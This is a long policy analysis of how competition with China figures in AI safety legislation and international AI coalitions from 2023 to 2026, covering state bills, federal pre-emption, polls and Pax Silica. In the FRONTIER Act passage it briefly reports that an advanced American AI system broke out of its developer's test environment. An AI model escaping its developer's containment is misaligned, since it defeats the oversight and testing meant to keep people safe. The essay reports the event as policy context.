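Supporters see it as a fairer alternative to rules made in Washington, Brussels or Silicon Valley. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the launch and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". For a country with no frontier developer, a seat in Shanghai and some training may well be worth more than an American promise to share AI's benefits later.

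China and the West also have some basis for agreement. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that major powers now worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek's policy names the same four. But the article's claim that a Shanghai laboratory "requires" testing before release is too strong, because the laboratory has no power over other companies.

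Sceptics think China mainly wants influence. A country that trains foreign officials and supplies free models can expect those officials' countries to adopt its standards and buy its equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI to the cheap Huawei equipment that American carriers later had to remove at great public expense. Sceptics can also point out that China urges caution about military AI at the United Nations while its army buys drone swarms.

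The two readings are compatible, since great powers often seek influence by offering something useful. The bigger problem for a slowdown is that the organisation's stated aims include no limit on training and no right to inspect a data centre, in China or anywhere else. Those aims are to promote cooperation and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair.

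## 2023 to 2026: China in the debates over AI safety laws

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the congressional AI commission, opposed the idea because he thought it would "simply benefit China". No government ordered a pause. Since then, lawmakers in America and Europe have mostly considered much lighter rules, under which companies would write safety plans, test their models and report accidents. Lobbyists and politicians have used Schmidt's argument against these rules too.

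Examples of the argument are easy to find, but its effect on decisions is harder to show because politicians do not always give their real reasons. Still, if fear of China decided these questions, safety laws should have become harder to pass after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and the politicians most hostile to China should have been the most opposed to safety rules. Neither has been consistently true.

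### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have needed a way to switch such a model off and, from 2026, would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

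Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* described most of the required safeguards as having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. These safeguards would have been cheap for a company that could afford a $100 million training run, but the fine for a first violation that did serious harm could have reached 10% of what the company had spent on computing power to train the model.

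California's chamber of commerce (CalChamber, 2024) said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's place as a global hub. OpenAI came closer to the China argument in an August 2024 letter, arguing that AI's importance to American competitiveness and national security called for federal rules instead of state ones.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention China. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation. But his main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. This objection supports a different law, possibly a broader one. He also rejected a view close to OpenAI's,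 that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security.

Newsom had heard from many investors and members of Congress who disliked the bill, and some may have raised China with him privately. In public, he defended a California industry and criticised the bill's design.

### Vance in Paris and OpenAI's request to the White House

The argument became more prominent after DeepSeek released R1. On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. Vance did not name China, but he almost certainly meant it when he warned other governments against cheap technology subsidised by authoritarian regimes,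 such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment.

No law depended on the speech, and the regulations he criticised most directly were European. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on AI, while China signed it. The declaration was non-binding and would have placed no burden on developers, so fear of losing a lead can hardly explain why the two countries refused to sign.

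OpenAI was much more explicit the following month, when it answered a White House request for ideas for a national AI plan. It argued that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" as American states passed their own AI laws. OpenAI wanted the federal government to shield companies from those laws if they voluntarily cooperated with federal testing. It applied the same reasoning to copyright, warning that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American ones could not.

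The copyright request shows that the argument can be used against any rule that costs an AI company money, whatever the rule protects.

OpenAI's position had also changed. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another committee that making companies get approval before a release would be "disastrous".

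The Trump administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money, which gave OpenAI part of what it wanted. However, officials already favoured light regulation, so they may have meant to do this anyway.

### The ten-year ban on state laws

House Republicans had meanwhile tried to go further. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, including any that required safety plans or governed hiring software. The bill set no federal standard to replace them.

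Senator Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, where the ban became a condition for some federal broadband money. At a hearing that May, he had argued that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by copying European regulation. The ban's supporters gave competition with China as one of their main reasons, along with the cost of complying with fifty sets of state laws.

This did not persuade enough of Cruz's colleagues. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee briefly agreed to a five-year version, then turned against it because it might block state protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI can imitate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once he had plainly lost. But Blackburn, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, who are among China's harshest critics in the Senate, all voted to let states keep regulating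 AI.

### The December 2025 executive order

Supporters of a moratorium soon tried again. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language. A draft executive order on the subject leaked the next day. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that the White House then appeared to pause the order, and describes criticism of such efforts from both parties and some governors. Congress again failed to pass a moratorium.

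On 11 December 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in which he wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. The order does not name the adversaries, but at the signing Trump contrasted the fifty approvals a company might need in America with China's single source of approval.

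The order makes three specific complaints about state laws:

- Fifty different sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups.
- Some state laws make developers build ideological bias into their models.
- Some state laws regulate activity outside the state's borders.

A politician could make any of these complaints even if China had no AI industry. The race with China makes them sound more urgent, but it is not evidence that any particular state law slows anyone down.

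Trump could not repeal state laws by himself, so he ordered his officials to put pressure on the states. The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge their AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department was to list the most onerous ones. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband funding. Trump also told Commerce to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the right to free speech. The newest state safety laws mostly require disclosure. California had enacted the best known of them, SB 53, only a few months earlier (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*).

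The administration had already removed a federal rule of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department on their safety tests and how they protected their models' weights. Complying probably took companies little more than staff time. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and in the December order he called Biden's policy an attempt "to paralyze this industry".

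### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't require outside audits.

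In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to let companies comply with California's AI rules by following federal or European commitments. It argued that the Space Race would have been harder to win if regulation had burdened the state's aerospace industry. Anthropic endorsed the state's AI safety bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it that September, eight months after DeepSeek's R1 model had alarmed American politicians. He had vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, before most of them had heard of DeepSeek. If fear of China had been decisive, one would expect him to have signed the earlier bill and vetoed the later one.

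SB 1047 was the more demanding bill, however. If a developer spent $25 billion on computing power for one model, the low end of the range that Astral Codex Ten gave for coming models, the largest fine for a first violation would have been $2.5 billion under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. Newsom may therefore have vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 because of what they would cost developers, whatever he thought about China.

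New York followed in December, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump's order against state laws. The act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June allowed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeated violations. Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million and brought the law closer to California's. She said she wanted a common standard for the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind.

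The law's opponents did mention China. Leading the Future, a political fund that technology investors and executives launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, campaigned against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, when he ran for Congress. It claimed that a patchwork of state laws would help China win the race for AI leadership. The industry secured a weaker law, and fear of the fund may have contributed, but Hochul explained the changes as a way to be consistent with California.

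Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026, after the federal government had threatened to sue states and withhold money from them. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it is the only one of the three to require third-party audits, which are a heavier burden than disclosure because a developer has to let outsiders check its work.

### Delays to the EU's AI Act

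The European Union also postponed some of its rules, and Americans sometimes cite this as proof that even Europe has accepted the need to compete. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay. Most of these rules will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028.

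The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The total is about 5% to 9% of the system's price, a noticeable burden for a small software company. The Commission justified the delay mainly by the late arrival of the technical standards that companies need to comply, but it also wanted to make European firms more competitive. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in 2024 that Europe was falling behind America and China. American officials and companies also pressed for looser rules, so China was at most one reason among several.

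The delay postponed rules for hiring software but left in place the rules closest to the American debate about frontier safety, those for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of these models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

### The state of federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state AI laws, but it had not done so by late November 2026. By then, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, had contested every federal attempt to override them since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can override these laws.

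The most detailed attempt is the Great American AI Act, a draft published in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would block state rules on the development of AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use them. Unlike the ten-year ban, it would replace the state rules it blocks. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would become national, and state attorneys general could help enforce them. The draft would also raise the authorised budget of CAISI, the federal testing body, from $15 million to $100 million a year. The California rules it would override are those on summaries of training data and part of a law on watermarking AI-generated content.

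The draft followed a new Illinois bill and a White House order on AI security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so the states were still influencing Washington at least as much as it was restraining them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

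In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains that the bill's reporting duties cover catastrophic risks from models that a company uses only internally. China's registration rules exempt such models. The table compares the possible fines.

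| Measure | Outcome | Largest fine | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | 10% of training compute costs, 30% for later violations | Yearly |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | None required |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | $1 million per violation per day | For the largest developers |
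| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None required, but the Commission may evaluate models |

A company that violated the FRONTIER Act for a whole year could owe $365 million, about 1.5% of a $25 billion training budget. That is large enough for a finance department to take seriously, but a company that complied would pay only for the plans, tests and audits.

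The Senate is considering a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz was negotiating a bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge that decision in court. The bill would also override state laws. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

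A year earlier, Cruz had cited China as a reason to stop states from regulating AI. He still wants a single national standard, but he is now discussing federal powers stronger than anything in SB 53. His case suggests that the China argument can influence which level of government regulates AI without determining whether AI is regulated at all.

None of these bills had enough support to pass in September, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gives several reasons, most of which do not depend on competition with China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, cited the American edge over China. John Barrasso, a Senate Republican leader, pointed to the short timetable and other priorities. Maria Cantwell, a senior Democrat, opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Many Republicans want companies to help write the rules, and some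 Democrats distrust rules written that way.

### China as an argument for safety rules

Supporters of safety rules also cite China, arguing that requiring companies to protect their models' weights helps protect the American lead from Chinese spies. SB 1047 would have required safeguards against theft by sophisticated attackers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* has a section on the security of model weights and data centres, and another on international coalitions that would align AI standards.

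Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act the same week that an advanced American AI system broke out of its developer's test environment. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, quotes her as saying of innovation and guardrails that "both are necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". Johnson also fears falling behind but draws the opposite conclusion.

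Anthropic also combined the two aims in March 2025, when it answered the same White House request as OpenAI. It asked for government tests of whether models threaten national security, better security at AI laboratories and tighter chip controls. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports both AI safety rules and chip controls. Like Leading the Future, which it opposes, Public First Action talks about China.

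Josh Hawley evidently sees no conflict between opposing China and regulating American companies, and is perhaps the clearest example of this position in Congress. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut off AI trade and research cooperation with China. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal also have a bill that would require the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control.

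The argument for security rules has limits, though, because strong security can be expensive. Researchers at RAND judged in 2024 that AI companies could not yet stop the most determined attacks by the most capable states, and that doing so would take years. A rule strict enough to keep China out could slow American developers much more than the reporting rules that lobbyists call burdensome. Some safety rules also conflict with secrecy, since a company that publishes details of its models and tests may help its Chinese competitors. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by letting companies remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from their public reports.

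Security rules also do not stop a model in a secure American data centre from harming people through its own behaviour. A legislator who supports safety only as protection against China has a good reason to protect the model's weights, but less reason to require tests for loss of control.

### What Americans tell pollsters

An early experiment tested whether talk of a race changes people's minds. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, whose report *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* appeared in 2019, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov. Every participant read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

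- A national security official urged America to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking made a similar case by appealing to the common good of humanity.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China on avoiding the dangers, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both.

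The articles did little to change these answers. Only the group that read Musk's warning agreed significantly more with cooperating than with investing. Support for one policy was almost uncorrelated with support for the other (−0.05). Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race has to explain the trade-off between the two policies.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It predates ChatGPT by four years, and its questions were about military AI rather than safety laws. It also measured the effect of reading one short article, whereas Americans have since heard politicians talk about an AI race for years. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a single speech about China turns the public against caution.

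Gallup asked 3,128 American adults a more direct question in April and May 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The other 11% were unsure. Support for rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

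Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Schmidt's organisation, which wants America to stay ahead of China and so had little reason to tilt the question towards caution. But the question presented slower development, rather than a Chinese lead, as the trade-off for safety. Some of those who chose rules would presumably have answered differently if rules had meant falling behind China. The mention of "data security" may also have attracted people who care more about protecting their bank details than about frontier models.

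A better question would specify how many months of delay a rule would cause and how large the American lead is. Someone who would give up two weeks of an eight-month lead might well refuse to give up all of it. The Gallup result shows broad support for safety rules in principle, but not how much of the lead voters would give up for them.

### What experts think about competitive pressure

Specialists are worried about the race itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 study that asked 272 AI experts from many countries to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The study had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

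One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states racing for advantage release unsafe systems. On a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), the experts gave it an average severity of 3.49, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest. They put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%), compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

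A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so the threshold is much lower than human extinction. The category also covers races between American companies, so the share of the 16.6% that comes from rivalry with China is unknown. Saeri and colleagues note that the figures summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. The panel included Stephen Cave, who had warned against race talk in 2018, but one participant among 272 could hardly change the average.

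The experts also estimated the risks if governments and companies adopt practical safety measures. In that case, they put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks, but above 10% for only five. Competitive dynamics was not among the five, so the experts expected the measures to reduce its chance of causing a catastrophe from 16.6% to between 5% and 10%. This is encouraging for supporters of safety laws, but it assumes that governments and companies adopt the measures, and competitive pressure is one reason they might not.

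### Why Congress has not followed public opinion

Law differs from public opinion mostly at the federal level. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote and the laws in California and New York matched the polls. But Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier models, although about four in five Republican voters told Gallup that they wanted safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

Answering a survey takes little effort, and few people choose a candidate because of AI policy. A member of Congress can therefore ignore a large majority that doesn't care very much, especially when a well-funded group such as Leading the Future is ready to spend on the other side. However, pressure from companies does not fully explain Congress's inaction. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 several technology executives were asking for regulation themselves, while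 Trump and Congress showed no hurry.

The Speaker largely controls which bills reach the House floor, so the China argument can help to stop a bill there even if it persuades few voters and only a minority of senators. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that at the end of September, after AI executives had met Trump at the White House, Speaker Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation.

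China may not be the main reason even for Johnson. He also said the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, and Trump called the issue a "hoax". Two legislators who agree about China could still vote differently on a safety rule because they disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

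## Coalitions of democracies: what has been proposed and built

A government that fears losing ground by regulating AI alone could ask its allies to adopt the same rules. Common rules would not slow China, but companies could no longer threaten to move to a laxer democracy, and one set of tests might satisfy several regulators. No single country controls the chip supply chain, but allies could use their combined control of it. Since 2020, democratic governments have set up groups for both purposes.

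### What allies could coordinate on

Supply chains give allies the clearest reason to cooperate, because several countries each make something the others need. But a joint ban on sales to China is fragile. Suppose a ban on a chipmaking tool works only if every country that makes the tool enforces it, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so for ten years. A ban by three countries would then have a 73% chance (0.9³) of lasting the decade, and a ban by eight would have a 43% chance. A small group that controls the bottlenecks is therefore better suited to denying technology to a rival.

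Safety standards work better when more countries adopt them. Each country that requires a test increases the number of customers a developer would lose by refusing it, and the requirement stays in force elsewhere if one country drops it. But a Dutch law that keeps an unsafe model off the Dutch market can't stop the model from escaping from a data centre in Texas. Rules about loss of control therefore have to apply where companies train their models, which among democracies nearly always means the United States.

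Countries without a frontier developer also want *model access*, a promise that they can use the best models and test them before release. For now they depend on goodwill. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the world's leading testing bodies.

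Safety research is easier for allies to share and leads to less disagreement, though some of it also makes models more useful. Deterrence requires the largest commitment, since allies would have to promise to help each other against AI-enabled attacks or Chinese trade retaliation.

| Partner | What it brings | Reason to join | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Frontier models and chip design | Controls on China fail if allies keep selling | Dislike of outside limits on its companies |
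| Japan and South Korea | Chipmaking tools, materials and memory | Good relations with Washington, support for their own chip industries | Large trade with China |
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | American security protection | ASML's sales to China |
| Taiwan | A large share of the most advanced chips | Protection from Beijing | Allies may need it less once they have similar factories |
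| Britain | Expertise in testing models | Access to American models and investment | Wants China in a safety agreement |
| Gulf states | Money and cheap energy | American chips | Business with China |
| India | Engineers and a very large market | Fear of being left out | A tradition of avoiding alliances |

### Groups for research and testing

Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which began in June 2020 with 15 members, including the European Union. The first Trump administration had stayed out because it worried that the group would burden American companies, but it changed its mind in May 2020, partly out of fear of China. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, said democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" against civil liberties. GPAI mostly wrote reports and had no power over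 anyone. In 2024 it merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, bringing its membership to 44.

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, began the Hiroshima process on advanced AI in May 2023 and agreed a code of conduct for developers that October. Companies that follow it are expected to test their models for serious risks, report publicly on what the models can do, and protect the model weights from theft. The code does not mention China, and it is voluntary, with no penalty for companies that ignore it. In 2025 about twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, filed the first reports on how they follow the code. Outsiders can use these reports to compare companies' practices, although the companies describe their own conduct.

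The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the group closest to frontier safety, began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. It brought together government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its members described themselves as technical organisations. In their first joint exercise, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, made-up answers and skill in several languages. Small differences in method affected the results, which matters if one country is to trust another's tests.

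Just over a year later, the network removed "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that, after a meeting in San Diego, the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported that the change reflected a "re-focus" on testing methods. Britain and the United States had already dropped the word from the names of their own institutes.

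The new name may have kept Washington involved. Members later met in Seoul and produced a guide to good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. But the network cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release, and a member that finds something alarming can only warn its own government.

### Pax Silica

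The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and Australia signed the founding declaration with the United States. The Netherlands, Israel and the United Arab Emirates took part without signing, and Taiwan, Canada and the EU attended as observers, according to BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, compared Pax Silica's future importance to that of the G7.

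Israel soon signed, and Qatar became the eighth member on 12 January 2026, MeriTalk reported. India had missed the launch, and some people there worried that it had lost its chance. It joined in February, on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting (Bhandari, 2026). In June, the European Commission announced that the EU had joined too, and promised new opportunities for European business (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

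Members had different reasons for joining. Asia Times argued that Japan and South Korea pleased the Trump administration by signing and could still pursue their own chip projects. The declaration also promises partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, which matters to countries that fear American protectionism.

On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Helberg said Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would follow within about a week, according to *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026).

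The San Francisco Declaration covers sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technologies include software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power networks and communications. Five working groups will deal with pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

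American officials now call the technology "super intelligence", so the pact is formally meant to protect the supply chains of superintelligence. Its stated aims cover theft, disruption and hostile control of infrastructure, but not models that their own makers cannot control.

The declaration does not name China either. The State Department had said at the launch, in a statement quoted by LatestLY, that Pax Silica was "not about isolating others". But the declaration's language about economic coercion and non-market practices is a standard diplomatic way of referring to Beijing. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* calls Pax Silica an attempt to build a coalition to compete with China. Beijing sees it that way too. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology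 Daily, accused the signatories of forming an "exclusive small circle".

Pax Silica has few visible results so far. The San Francisco Declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, according to ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found no record of how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, with eight days to apply.

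Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines, a partner in the pact, protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub the size of about 3,000 football fields, according to Maxwell (2026) in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*.

Pax Silica is hard to describe as a coalition of democracies, because its members include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies without competitive national elections. Both have energy and capital that the supply chain needs, but their membership weakens the claim that the group exists to defend democratic values.

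### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a programme to export American AI. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. Packages selected by the Commerce Department become eligible for federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order is meant to make other countries less dependent on AI from "our adversaries", without naming China. It requires the companies to obey export controls and secure their systems, but does not require them to test models for dangerous abilities.

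The programme and Pax Silica complement each other, since a supplier of lithography machines or memory may also be a customer for American models. But a customer has less say than a partner, and an ally that buys a complete American package has to trust that Washington will not cut it off in a later dispute.

| Initiative | Main activity | Names China as the reason? | Restricts anything for safety? |
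|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI, 2020 | Research and policy advice | No, but an American official did | No |
| G7 Hiroshima process, 2023 | Code of conduct and company reports | No | Only by voluntary promise |
| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Shared testing methods | No | No |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | Supply-chain coordination | No, though its language suggests China | No |
| American AI Exports Program, 2025 | Sale of American AI packages | No, it refers to "adversaries" | No |

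### Coalitions that would also share safety rules

Several proposals would go much further. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar et al., December 2024) argued that the United States had to begin a serious joint effort with its allies to "secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Its other two authors were Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny, who led RAND. The subtitle pairs threat assessment with coalition defence, and the two belong together because a government has to know what a hostile state or terrorist could do with a new model before it can prepare. Much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret, so companies cannot obtain it, but close allies already share some of it.

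Such a coalition would make democracies safer from other people's AI. It would also need to test American models, since an attacker could use those. The safety benefit would mainly be protection against misuse, because a shared defence against bioterrorism does little about a developer that loses control of its own system.

The most detailed plan is in section five of an essay from June 2026 by Dario Amodei. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a global coalition that would make membership steadily more attractive and exclusion steadily more costly. He develops the "entente" he described in 2024 into six kinds of cooperation:

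- Members share chips and chipmaking tools freely and deny them to adversaries.
- They coordinate rules against biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.
- They spread AI's benefits, for instance by aligning their approval of new medicines.
- They defend each other with AI, including cyberdefences, drones and shared intelligence.
- They reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.
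- They work together to limit the damage if AI causes mass unemployment.

Under his proposed safety rules, an outside tester would check models above a certain level of compute for cyber and biological dangers, loss of control, and the ability to automate AI research. Governments could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. If members adopted compatible standards, a company would not have to satisfy a different regulator in every country.

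Amodei would start the coalition with democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, which makes the plan easier to accept but means nobody could hold the strongest member to its promises.

As of December 2026, the United States would not meet the coalition's standard. No federal law requires such tests, and the bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models is still under negotiation. A strict version of the condition about repression might also exclude some members of Pax Silica, whose money and energy the coalition would want.

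Amodei also complains that governments treat AI as an instrument of trade policy, used to spread their "technology stack" around the world. The American export programme largely does this. His plan makes access to chips a reward for good conduct as well as a source of sales.

"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, described that exchange more precisely. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and keep chips away from countries that refused to do the same. The proposal is modelled on the nuclear bargain, in which countries got help with civilian reactors in return for inspections. China could also join, at least on paper. The difficulty is again American conduct, because the United States has the most valuable technology and would have to accept the inspections it demanded of others.

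### Joint laboratories

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a popular model for AI cooperation. Its member states pay for machines that none of them would build alone. A "CERN for AI" could give researchers from many countries enough compute to study frontier models without depending on a company.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published the best-known European proposal for a "CERN for AI". The laboratory would build trustworthy general-purpose AI and cost about €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. Its annual cost would be many times CERN's budget, but only about 3% of what four American technology companies spent on capital equipment in 2025. A laboratory of that size could do excellent safety research, but it would struggle to overtake the leading AI companies, and trying to do so would add another competitor to the race.

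A joint laboratory could reduce racing only if it replaced other projects. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a laboratory in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban on everyone else. If the ban held, it would remove the incentive to cut corners to beat a rival. But the plan would also concentrate enormous power in one place, and companies worth trillions of dollars would have to give up their main ambition. China would have little reason to respect the ban unless it could join.

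CERN's founding convention also requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work. Those rules would suit a laboratory for safety research but hinder a coalition that wanted to keep its best methods from China. People who cite CERN as a model therefore need to explain whether they want its openness or only its shared budget.

### Plans led by Europe and middle powers

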